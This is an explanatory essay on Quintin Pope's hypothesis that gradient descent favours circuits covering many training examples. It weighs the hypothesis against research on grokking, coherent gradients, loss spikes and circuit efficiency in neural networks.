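# Quintin Pope's hypothesis that gradient descent prefers general circuits

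## The hypothesis and the argument for it

Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, may favour parts of a network that give right answers on many training examples over parts that each handle only one. The proposed reason is that a part that handles many examples is reinforced by each of them. Quintin Pope (2022) proposed this in *Hypothesis*, posted on 8 February on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Pope rated the idea "probably true" and said that no experiment had confirmed it. The post used the idea to explain grokking, a puzzling kind of delayed learning, and closed with some tentative remarks on AI alignment. Thirteen days later, Pope recommended the post as a personal favourite in reply to a request for reading by Hebbar (2022), *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, but admitted to being "not certain the hypothesis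 is correct".

### Networks, circuits and grokking

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network answers an example, a formula called the loss scores how wrong the answer is, and gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a few examples at a time, so each change suits those examples and may well make the network's answers to the others worse.

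A network can score perfectly on its training examples by storing the answers, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it has learned anything general. Researchers therefore also test networks on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. In a small example from *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), a network had to report whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. At first it learned the answers to its 1,200 training strings but did no better than chance on new ones. Its parameters showed that it failed because it was using all thirty digits, including 27 that have no bearing on the answer. With further training, the parameters attached to those 27 digits shrank to very low values, and the network got the new strings right.

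The hypothesis is about circuits, a notion that comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features the network detects and the weighted connections between them. In an image classifier, for instance, one circuit detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. Pope assumes this view of networks. Olah and colleagues called it speculative, and they found neurons that don't divide neatly into circuits, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

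An observation about a month old prompted the post. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 comes to 13. The network trained on half of the division table's 9,312 entries and reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy.

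Power and colleagues named this late success grokking. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that they discovered it by accident after letting a small network train far beyond the usual stopping point. The network received each of the 97 numbers as an unrelated symbol rather than a numeral, so it had to learn how the symbols were related from the table alone.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that large language models grok locally, with performance on a benchmark jumping some time after the loss on related training data had levelled off. It found no single moment at which a model had memorised most of its data and then improved sharply on most tests. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lag for five grammatical phenomena.

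### Why coverage should win

The changes after step 1,000 need explaining. A network that already answers every training question correctly has little error left to reduce, so it is not obvious why SGD would replace memorised answers that work.

Pope argues that each training example pushes the parameters towards whatever circuits answer it correctly. In a single pass through the data, a circuit that is right about five hundred examples gets five hundred such pushes, while a circuit that is right about one gets only one. The updates from all the other examples mostly damage a circuit that serves only one example. The extreme case is catastrophic forgetting, where a network learns one task and then loses it when trained on another. Shallow circuits, which handle one or a few examples, are easier to form, so they appear first, but they are also harder to keep. General circuits take longer to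 build but overtake the shallow ones over a long enough run.

The erosion step has good support. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network went from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it during a training run. The network forgot some examples repeatedly and never forgot others. This is what we would expect if some answers depend on shared circuits and others on private ones, though the counts alone can't show which circuits produced the answers.

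Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, intervened directly by giving each repeated text in a language model's training data its own set of neurons. These neurons were active only while the model trained on that text, so training on other texts could not interfere with them. Memorised content accumulated in these protected neurons and stayed there. Switching them off closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, and the model still did as well on unseen text as one trained in the ordinary way.

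In models without the sheltered neurons, Ghosal and colleagues also tried to remove memorised material after training. Removing ordinary stories harmed general ability more than removing random strings of tokens, which suggests that memorised natural text shares mechanisms with general language skill. Where it does, there may be no separate shallow circuit to compete with a general one and be worn away by training.

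How much of the work does erosion do? Quite possibly all of it. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, study a model in which each pattern in the data has a single learned strength *w* and a full strength *θ*. Whenever the pattern turns up, *w* moves a fraction *η* of the remaining distance towards *θ*. After every step, whether or not the pattern turned up, *w* shrinks by a fraction *d*. If the pattern turns up with probability *p* at each step, its average strength settles at

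*w\** = *θ* · (1 − *d*)*ηp* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*ηp*)

Take *η* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.001. A pattern that turns up in one step out of ten settles at 91% of full strength, and one that turns up in one step out of a thousand settles at 9%. Now set *d* to zero. Both patterns climb to 100%, the rare one merely later. So in this model frequent reinforcement buys speed, and only forgetting turns it into a lasting advantage. (Real circuits share parameters, and the strengths in this equation do not interact at all, so the percentages are no guide to any actual network.)

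Power and colleagues found that noise in the updates helped networks generalise, and that weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters towards zero, helped much more. Pope suggests that both work by degrading shallow circuits, so that general circuits take over sooner.

### Two answers, one head or two

The post illustrates the argument with the smallest possible case, a network that has to store two answers. The network stores them in attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the input to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits a head's work between a query-key circuit, which determines which symbols the head attends to, and an output-value circuit, which determines how an attended symbol affects the answer.

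Call the two inputs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). The network might use two heads, A and B. The query-key circuit of head A responds only to (x₁, y₁), whereupon its output-value circuit produces the first answer; head B does the same for (x₂, y₂) and the second answer. Alternatively, one head might respond to either input and produce whichever answer belongs to it. Suppose the training set holds 4,656 examples, as in the division run. In one pass through them, head A gets one push in its favour and 4,655 that are useless to it or worse. The combined head gets two in its favour. That is still a tiny number, but the equation of Gao and colleagues makes the strength of a rare pattern nearly proportional to how often it turns up, so twice the coverage would mean nearly twice the surviving strength. (This assumes that the two examples call for compatible changes to the parameters. If they pull the head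 in different directions, sharing it is no help.)

Sharing a head also has a drawback that the post does not discuss. Elhage and colleagues found that a head which raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the head stores where to attend separately from what to output. A head that holds the answers for (2, 5) and (3, 6) would probably interfere with (2, 6) and (3, 5) in the same way. If the training set contains those pairs, their gradients will oppose this interference.

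Both arrangements are look-up tables that have learned no arithmetic, and Pope expects both to fail completely on validation data. The example illustrates what the post means by a circuit's "generality", which is the number of training examples on which the circuit gives the right answer. "Coverage" is a less misleading name for this quantity, because a circuit can be general in this sense and still fail on data the network has never seen.

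### From coverage to the rule

A preference for coverage is not enough on its own to produce a network that can do multiplication. In a part of the argument he marks as more speculative, Pope proposes that merging continues at every level, with shallow circuits combining into slightly broader ones and those combining again. At some point a circuit can cover more correct answers only by starting to model the process that generated them. From then on, the pressure to cover the training data also improves performance on new data.

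The post's example is multiplication modulo a number *p*. If *p* = 7 and the inputs run from 0 to 6, there are only 49 pairs, few enough to count in full. The crude rule "answer xy" ignores the modulus and is right whenever the product is below 7. The rule "answer xy minus 7" is right for products from 7 to 13, and subtracting larger multiples of 7 handles the larger products in the same way.

| Rule | Products for which it is right | Pairs, out of 49 |
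|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 to 6 | 27 |
| xy − 7 | 7 to 13 | 9 |
| xy − 14 | 14 to 20 | 7 |
| xy − 21 | 21 to 27 | 3 |
| xy − 28 | 28 to 34 | 2 |
| xy − 35 | 35 to 41 | 1 |

On this account, the network midway through grokking consists of such partial rules, each correct in its own region. The last merger replaces them with one circuit that handles all 49 pairs by working out how many sevens to subtract and then subtracting them.

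Suppose the network trains on 24 of the pairs, picked at random. "Answer xy" will be right for about 13 of them, and for about 14 of the 25 pairs held back. A look-up table holding the same 13 training pairs would have the same coverage but get none of the held-back pairs right. Since coverage doesn't distinguish the formula from the table, the argument needs some reason why tables stop growing.

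Lack of room in the network as a whole, the obvious explanation for the merging, does not seem to fit the division network. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and found that they memorise until that capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. At that rate, the division network's 400,000 parameters could hold about 1.4 million bits, more than forty times the roughly 31,000 bits in its training set of 4,656 answers drawn from 97 symbols, yet it still generalised. The estimate is rough, since it applies a figure for language models to a different task, but the margin is wide. If crowding drives the merging, it has to be crowding within single circuits, as Pope's wording suggests, and nobody had measured that.

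Each partial rule also covers less of the table as the modulus grows. Modulo 7, "answer xy" covers 55% of the table. Modulo 97, it covers 652 of 9,409 pairs, or 7%, and the remaining pairs need as many as 95 further rules. The network also receives its numbers as bare symbols, so it has no ordinary product to start from. Power and colleagues point out that, for such a network, multiplication modulo a prime *p* with zero left out is the same task as addition modulo *p* − 1 with different labels.

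Pearce and colleagues examined a network that had grokked addition modulo 67 and found periodic patterns. The network in effect places the numbers around a circle, where sums wrap around automatically, and combines several such circles that turn at different speeds. This looks quite unlike a patchwork of subtractions, so the subtraction rules are best read as an illustration of how a partial rule can gain coverage, not as a guess about what is inside a trained network. The merging also doesn't always happen. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues never generalised within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table.

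Pope saw signs of merging in the loss curves from a replication of the grokking result, where sudden spikes in training loss coincide with spikes in validation loss. In Pope's interpretation, a broader circuit takes over from several narrow ones at each spike. Pope concedes that it is unclear why a takeover would briefly make the network worse. Perhaps the old and new circuits both respond to the same example for a while, and their combined output overshoots.

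The post also proposes scoring how much each neuron contributes to each answer, to see whether a small group of neurons comes to matter for more answers as training proceeds. Another proposed test is to delete the most important neurons at successive stages of training and see whether the damage grows. Either result would be evidence that general circuits replace shallow ones, but neither would show that coverage was the reason. To test that, Pope could only suggest finding a general circuit and a set of shallow ones that make the same predictions, and recording which of them gradient descent strengthens.

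## How shared examples strengthen a circuit

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) set out nearly the same idea two years before Pope's post, in terms of gradients instead of circuits. The post does not mention the paper, so the two seem to be independent. For each training example, gradient descent calculates how every parameter should change to improve the model's answer. This list of changes is the example's gradient. Gradient descent then adds the lists and moves the parameters in proportion to the total. Chatterjee hypothesised that similar examples have similar gradients, which add up, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

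### Adding up the gradients

Suppose the network could improve its answer to example *a* in two equally good ways, using two separate parts of itself, and the same goes for example *b*. One of the ways is common to both examples. The gradient of *a* is then g_a1 + g_ab and the gradient of *b* is g_b1 + g_ab, where g_ab is the change that helps both. The total is

g = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

so the shared part of the network changes twice as much as either private part. This is Pope's case of the two stored answers, with the shared part in the role of the combined attention head.

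The gap widens with the number of examples. Suppose there are 100 examples, and each one's gradient is the sum of a component shared by all the examples and a private component, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The summed gradient then has length 100 along the shared direction and 1 along each private one. For a small step, the improvement on an example is proportional to the dot product of its own gradient and the summed gradient. The shared component contributes 100 to that product and the private component contributes 1, so about 99% of the improvement on any example comes from the shared component.

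The loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the summed gradient. Multiplying out that square gives one term for each example and one for each pair of examples. For *m* gradients of equal length, the total grows as *m* if they are all at right angles to each other, because the pair terms vanish, and as *m*² if they all point in the same direction. With 100 examples, the total is 100 times larger in the second case.

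A bigger push speeds up learning, but it doesn't always lead to a larger share in the end. In the model of Gao and colleagues, it did so only when something also eroded the rarer patterns. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a small example in which a bigger push does lead to a larger share. The model is a weighted sum of features, trained on four examples. Each example has one private feature and one that all four share, and the model answers correctly when the weights on these two features add up to 1. All the weights start at zero. The shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight, so when the two add up to 1, the shared weight is 0.8 and the private weight is 0.2. On a fifth example, which was held back from training and has an unfamiliar private feature, the shared weight alone takes the model 80% of the way to the right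 answer. With 100 training examples, it would take the model 99% of the way.

The shared weight keeps its lead in this model because both kinds of weight reduce the same error, and the private weights stop growing once that error is gone. So sharing can bring a lasting advantage even though the model includes no forgetting, provided that the shared and private solutions start equal.

Chatterjee's version also fixes a weakness in the argument from coverage, which could not distinguish a formula from a look-up table with the same number of right answers. If one of the 100 examples is removed, the shared push drops from 100 to 99, while that example's private push disappears. Chatterjee connects this with algorithmic stability, a result from learning theory: if the outcome of training hardly depends on any single example, the network should do about as well on new examples as on old ones. A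 table that stores 13 products isn't stable in this sense, because each entry depends entirely on its own example. The 13 examples change the same circuit in different ways, whereas examples that fit a formula change it in the same way. It therefore seems better to say that gradient descent favours *changes* that many examples share, and to treat the number of right answers as a rough stand-in for how widely a change is shared.

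### Shuffled labels and clipped gradients

Chatterjee admits that the hypothesis is hard to test directly, because the examples that count as similar change as the network learns. In the first experiment, he therefore made examples less similar by shuffling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. He trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on each of the five versions, without weight decay or any other aid to generalisation.

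The network fitted all five versions perfectly, but took longer when Chatterjee had shuffled more labels. Within each version, it learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones, and it learned the correctly labelled images more slowly when there were fewer of them. These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit any other theory in which networks learn regular patterns before exceptions. Chatterjee also compared the gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled images, using a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights, and called the difference "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

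The second experiment is more telling, because it changed how the gradients combine. In each batch of 100 examples, and for each parameter separately, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme per-example gradients to the level of the less extreme ones. This weakened any change that came from only one or two examples. With at least two gradients clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the proportion of labels that were correct, which means the network more or less stopped memorising the wrong ones. Under heavy clipping, however, accuracy on both training and test images peaked and then fell, partly because the clipped steps no longer moved in the direction that lowers the loss.

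For a larger network, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how many examples the average example helps at a given step, counting itself. The score is 1 if every example helps only itself, and it equals the number of examples if all gradients are identical. (The 100 examples above would score about 50.) They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and computed the score on 50,000 of them. The score began near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the loss came down, and returned to about 1 at the end. When they replaced the photographs with random noise, the network could still memorise the labels, but its gradients had much less in common.

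Twenty or forty out of 50,000 is a real effect, but far less than if everything were shared. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample held about 50 pictures of each, and the figure might mean that examples mostly help others of their own class. An average can't show whether they do, and it can also mislead. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the score rose surprisingly high even on noise, and only a layer-by-layer breakdown restored a clear difference from real data, in the first few layers. Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved an upper limit on the gap between training and test loss, which shrinks as the gradients agree more, but they describe it as extremely loose.

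Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose much the same mechanism for large language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, a 2026 workshop paper. They hypothesise that gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions, which inherently generalise. They used the emergence of circuits as a test case and found that the hypothesis could explain it. Rosser (2026) starts from a similar premise in *Gradient Atoms*, that fine-tuning often teaches a model broad concepts shared by many examples. Rosser breaks down the gradients of individual training documents to look for components they share.

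Sharing also has limits in language models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes an abrupt slowdown in training to what it calls zero-sum learning, in which the gradients of different examples become systematically opposed, so improving on some examples makes the model worse on others. The pair terms in the squared gradient are then mostly negative, and more examples no longer mean a larger gradient.

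### Once the network has memorised

In each of these cases the shared solution comes first, or at least grows fastest, but in grokking it comes last. The addition of gradients therefore does not explain why a network memorises before it generalises, and Pope must separately assume that shallow circuits are easier to form.

That assumption is plausible for modular arithmetic. A network that receives the numbers as bare symbols starts with no features that connect 3 × 5 and 4 × 6, so their gradients will have little in common until it learns some. Chatterjee points out more generally that similarity between examples depends on the network's current parameters and develops during training. The low scores at the start of the ImageNet run fit this too.

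The picture of a circuit being rewarded each time it is right has a more basic problem, which is that the gradient depends on the remaining error. In a network that outputs probabilities and trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's push towards the right answer is proportional to one minus the probability the network already gives that answer. At a probability of 0.99 the push is 0.01, so a hundred such examples together push about as hard as one example that the network gets completely wrong. A circuit that is right about five hundred examples gets five hundred pushes per pass, but each may be very small.

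Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Pope's post that if the memorised answers all had a probability of about 1, the gradients would be zero and the network would stop changing, at least without something like weight decay. Since the network does change, memorisation must leave some error. Shah suggested a reason close to Pope's own, that only one training example reinforces each memorised answer, so training may raise its probability to 0.95 but not to 0.99. Gradient descent could then still strengthen a general circuit that removes the remaining error.

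For a general circuit to replace memorised answers, it must gain strength and the memorised answers must also disappear. If the four-example model starts with every private weight at 1 and the shared weight at 0, all its answers are right, so all the gradients are zero and no weight changes, even though the shared weight could serve all four examples. Training on a few examples at a time makes no difference, because each example's gradient is also zero.

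Adding weight decay shrinks each private weight slightly, which creates a small error. The gradient corrects this error by increasing the shared weight four times as much as each private weight. After many rounds, the weights end up close to 0.8 and 0.2, almost exactly where they would have ended up if they had started at zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe weight decay in similar terms, as a "background force" towards zero that only strong gradient directions overcome.

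Real networks rarely reach an error of exactly zero, so noise and interference between examples can partly wear down a shallow circuit. This effect shrinks as the fit improves, because examples that the network already answers well barely change its weights. This weakens Pope's claim that all the other training examples wear the circuit down. The claim holds best while the network still gets many of those examples wrong.

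Grokking also happens, though much less, in networks that train on all their examples at once and without weight decay, where neither of the eroding forces that Pope relies on is present. In the comments, Pope attributed this to badly sized steps, which would add a little noise, and speculated that perfectly tuned steps might prevent grokking altogether. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization: a discussion* reports that networks that generalise without weight decay or similar measures usually do so before they have memorised everything. We would expect this from the four-example model, because once no error remains, nothing drives a shared solution that has not already begun to develop.

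### Can a network change its method without getting worse?

Pope remarked that weight decay and similar pressures help to remove shallow circuits, but one commenter doubted that better general circuits would replace them. The commenter pointed out that a piece of metal would have lower energy as a single crystal, yet most metals stay divided into small grains because rearranging the atoms first takes energy. Shallow circuits might persist for the same reason. Each contributes to correct answers, so removing one makes the network worse before it can improve.

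The reply to this was that, with so many parameters, a network should rarely reach a point where no small change helps, and that there will almost always be some way to adjust the parameters that weakens the shallow circuit and strengthens the general one while keeping the loss about the same.

The commenter was not persuaded, citing experience designing computer chips. One circuit for multiplying numbers uses a cascade of adders, and another uses Karatsuba's method of splitting the numbers into halves. No series of small edits turns the first into the second while keeping it working. Having many parameters does not guarantee that small changes can keep improving a circuit, either. A memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any single one makes it worse, although changing many together might improve it. The counting argument relies on the parameters being independent, but training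 makes them depend on one another.

The defender of the idea proposed running both methods side by side. If the output is *a* times the result of multiplier A plus (1 − *a*) times the result of multiplier B, the answer stays correct as *a* slides from 1 to 0. But the network must already contain both multipliers, which the defender conceded was unlikely to happen spontaneously. The commenter called this pruning, because the network goes from A + B to B rather than from A to B.

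I think the commenter is right about that, and that it costs Pope less than it seems to.

The post assumes that a partly built general circuit contributes a little to each answer from early on, so the process it describes is roughly pruning. In the four-example model, weight decay produces this kind of gradual change, and the error stays tiny throughout. But the shared solution in that model is a single weight. In a real network, it may consist of several parts that are useless without one another, and the gradient does little to help build the first of them. The spikes in training loss that Pope interpreted as takeovers also fit poorly with a smooth path, since the loss would not need to rise along it.

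*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* is closer to the commenter's view. Once a network has a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than overhauling it, even if a simpler solution exists elsewhere. On this view, SGD should tend to end up with combinations of shallow circuits, whereas Pope expects them to merge into one.

### A bias in the starting weights

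A rival view is that gradient descent contributes much less to generalisation. Most random settings of a network's parameters produce fairly simple functions. Perhaps networks generalise because simple functions are so common among the possible solutions that almost any search method would find one.

The evidence Pope discusses comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, which sampled random networks, without training them, until one had low error on the training set. Networks found this way also did well on test data, and their test predictions correlated strongly with those of networks trained by SGD. The random sampling used no gradients, so agreement between gradients cannot be necessary for generalisation.

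Pope answers that both biases can exist. The two methods may agree because they are fitting the same data, and either one will fit a tight cluster of examples more readily than an outlier. General circuits also tend to be simple, so the two biases would usually favour the same solution. The main difference might be that a bias in SGD makes learning faster, and the step from *m* to *m*² gives some support to that suggestion.

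Chatterjee's clipping experiment reduced memorisation by changing only how the gradients were combined, while keeping the same random starting weights. That is hard to explain by the starting weights alone. But it doesn't cleanly refute that explanation, because the random-sampling result concerns networks that fit their training data, and the clipped networks no longer fitted the wrong labels. A fairer test would compare two ways of combining gradients that reach the same training loss from the same starting weights.

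The two biases may not be separable. Researchers have constructed starting weights from which gradient descent fits the training data but generalises badly. Chatterjee suggests that these weights make the network process similar examples differently, so their gradients have less in common and the network has to fit the examples one by one.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows how each bias can arise. It studies networks that start with very small weights and learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. On each plateau, the network behaves like a smaller one with only a few units (neurons or attention heads, for example), and each drop brings one or a few more into use. The paper calls a solution simple if it needs few units.

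In two-layer linear networks, weights grow exponentially along each direction, at a rate set by how strongly that direction links inputs to outputs across the training set. This link is an average over examples, so a pattern that many examples share tends to grow faster, which roughly matches Chatterjee's argument. Exponential growth also widens the gap between directions. If the weights along two directions start at 0.001 and one has twice the growth rate, the faster one reaches 1 when the slower one is only at about 0.03.

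In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights matter more than in linear networks. Weights there grow much as they would if each increased at a rate equal to its own square. Under that rule, if two weights start by chance at 0.002 and 0.001, the second has only about doubled by the time the first reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a consequence of this difference in simulations. Making all the links in the data equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks, but only shortened them in the attention model.

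Their networks move from simple solutions to complex ones, whereas Pope proposes that many narrow circuits merge into a few broad ones. A single unit that serves every example would be the simplest solution and also cover the most examples, so the two accounts can agree on what gradient descent favours but disagree on the order in which solutions appear. The mathematical analysis of this growth covers only two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues note that large random starting weights generally prevent learning in stages. A network that starts with large weights could therefore memorise first.

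## Whether the hypothesis explains grokking

### The dispute of 2022

The only rival explanation of grokking Pope knew of when writing the post was Rohin Shah's. Shah held that a network which has memorised its training data drifts more or less at random among settings that fit the data until it happens on the true rule. In Shah's account, gradient descent then soon makes the network confident in the rule because the rule is simple. Pope thought it more likely that shallow circuits merge step by step, so that nothing complicated has to appear all at once.

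Pope's main evidence was how slowly the network generalised. In Power and colleagues' division run, validation accuracy rose between about step 30,000 and step 800,000, and the rise looks abrupt only because the published graph has a logarithmic axis. Pope argued that a network that had stumbled on the rule should have switched to it faster. Shah replied that gradients are tiny once the network has memorised the answers, so even the right rule would gain strength slowly. Pope also noticed, in a replication, that validation loss began to fall around step 13,000, about 10,000 steps before training loss did. Shah admitted that this was not predicted by the view that the network wanders until it finds the rule. It is also hard to explain under Pope's hypothesis, in which the gradients that build a general circuit come from training error.

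Shah suggested testing this by multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by 100 once grokking had begun. If tiny gradients were the only thing slowing the network, grokking should then finish about 100 times sooner. Shah did not expect merging to speed up in the same way, because it has to happen in sequence. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried the test on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy, but a tenfold increase cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah called this relatively strong evidence for the wandering story.

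Further runs contradicted this. Pope trained a network at the normal learning rate for 1,000 steps and then raised the rate. At 50 times the normal rate the network generalised sooner, but at 10 times it never fully generalised. In both runs, training accuracy first dropped to the level of validation accuracy, and the two then rose together, at least for a while. Lieberum found that no increase in the rate helped on a harder task, combining permutations of five objects. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well from the start of training, but switching to it once grokking had begun destroyed the network's progress.

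Shah conceded that one can't just raise the learning rate tenfold once grokking starts. This removed an argument for wandering but gave merging little support, because the higher rates had made the network lose part of what it had memorised and so changed the process they were meant to speed up.

The two disagreed less than it seems. Shah thought that the merging of shallow circuits "probably is how most neural networks work", and that it explains why their loss usually falls smoothly. On this view, grokking is an exception that occurs in tasks so simple that they have no solutions between a look-up table and the true rule. If so, grokking is a poor place to look for merging.

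### Inside networks that grok

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Lieberum soon studied the parameters of one such network and worked out the method it used by the end of training. The network was a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs and strong weight decay. Like the network that Pearce and colleagues examined, it treats numbers as positions on circles, and it uses five rotation speeds.

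Because they knew the finished circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. At each stage, they deleted the part of the network's outputs that belonged to one of these speeds and measured how much the training loss rose. If a network only memorises, the deletion should barely affect its loss. The effect began to grow soon after epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and increased smoothly, while the ordinary training loss stayed almost flat. Validation loss dropped sharply only after about epoch 9,000, because what remained of the memorising circuit spoiled the answers to new pairs until weight decay removed it.

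This rules out random wandering, at least for this network. It also fits the part of Pope's account in which a half-built general circuit contributes a little to every answer from early on and gradually improves. But it doesn't show that shallow circuits combine. The measurement only separates the finished circuit from everything else, so it can't distinguish a set of partial rules from memorisation.

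Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, come closer to Pope's proposed tests, which score and delete the most important neurons. Their network had to work out a property of three hidden digits in a string of 40. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest group that still gave all the network's answers. This group shrank from a large part of the 1,000 neurons at first to six or eight after grokking, when the rest of the network reproduced the answers less well than before.

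So a few neurons do come to serve all the examples, as Pope expected, but their origin gives less support to the merging account. These neurons were largely inactive while the network was memorising, and then their weights grew rapidly. The neurons responsible for memorising grew slightly and then died out. One group replaced the other, and there is no sign that the new circuit formed out of the old ones.

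Merrill and colleagues found one intermediate step, in modular addition. Before grokking, their network already answered some new pairs correctly, in about the proportion expected if it treated *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* as the same and looked up the mirrored pair in its memory. Shah had noticed the same pattern in Lieberum's addition runs, where validation accuracy was close to a half when training accuracy reached 100%. A memorized entry that works for both orders of a sum covers two examples, which is the kind of small merger that Pope describes. Division has no such symmetry, and on division Merrill and colleagues' network got almost no new pairs right before it grokked. Nobody in these studies found another step between entries that cover two examples and a rule that covers them all.

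Nor did either study record how strongly the gradient reinforced each circuit, as Pope's test of coverage requires.

### Loss spikes and slingshots

Pope also interpreted the spikes in the loss curves as signs of merging. Four months later, *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) gave a different explanation. Thilak and colleagues trained networks on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that takes relatively larger steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. Long after the network had fitted its training data, its last-layer weights repeatedly grew fast, the loss spiked, and the weights stopped growing for a time. Validation accuracy tended to jump at these moments. When they changed a setting that limits how far Adam can enlarge its steps, the spikes disappeared, and the network had still not generalised after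 500,000 training steps.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the spikes to rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the network's score for the right answer is far enough above the others, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The push towards the right answer then becomes zero, but tiny pushes away from the wrong answers remain. These pushes would normally cancel out, and the imbalance makes the last layer's weights and inputs grow exponentially, until some examples lose their large margin and their gradients reappear. Adam scales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, which have been tiny, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than the previous one and the network's accuracy falls back to chance. Calculating just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes.

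This removes Pope's puzzle about why a takeover would briefly make the network worse, since the spike can occur without a takeover. But the spikes are linked to generalisation. Liu and colleagues also saw validation accuracy on modular division rise by a step at every spike. They suggest that each spike moves the network out of its current solution and lets training resume elsewhere. That would make the spikes a cause of generalisation rather than a symptom, which resembles Pope's other suggestion that noise helps by damaging shallow circuits.

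Generalisation does not require the spikes, though. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that limiting the size of the gradients, which made the spikes smaller, slowed generalisation but did not prevent it.

### Circuit efficiency

Shah's next explanation replaced random drift with a steady force. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that grokking occurs under three conditions. The task must allow both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that do well on the training data. The generalising circuit must be more efficient, meaning it produces equally strong outputs with smaller parameters. The network must also learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

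The force comes from weight decay. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and this usually requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore reduces the sum

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) · ‖*θ*‖²

where ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and *α* is the strength of the weight decay. If the network shifts the work from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one, it can stay just as confident at a lower penalty. Gradient descent has a reason to make this change even though every training answer is already right.

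Varma and colleagues checked the three conditions in a simulation with two fixed look-up tables, one correct on all the data and the other correct only on the training data. Gradient descent could adjust only the strength of each table. When all three conditions held, the generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never grew. When the network could learn both equally fast, validation loss fell at once. Both tables were correct on every training example, so coverage could not have decided the outcome.

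A generalising circuit should become more efficient than a memorising one as the dataset grows, because it already gives the right answer to new training examples, while a memorising circuit has to store each new answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each memorised answer takes one unit of parameter size and that the generalising circuit takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. With 500 examples, memorising needs half as much parameter size as generalising, and with 5,000 it needs five times as much. The two need the same amount at a critical dataset size, here 1,000 examples, and a network should grok only above it.

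Varma and colleagues measured how large the parameters of each kind of circuit need to be by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the generalising circuit. For outputs of a given strength, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, and the generalising networks did not. The required size varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller parameters than some generalising ones.

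The theory also predicted two things that nobody had reported. One was *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was smaller than a certain size, validation accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this too, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits alike.

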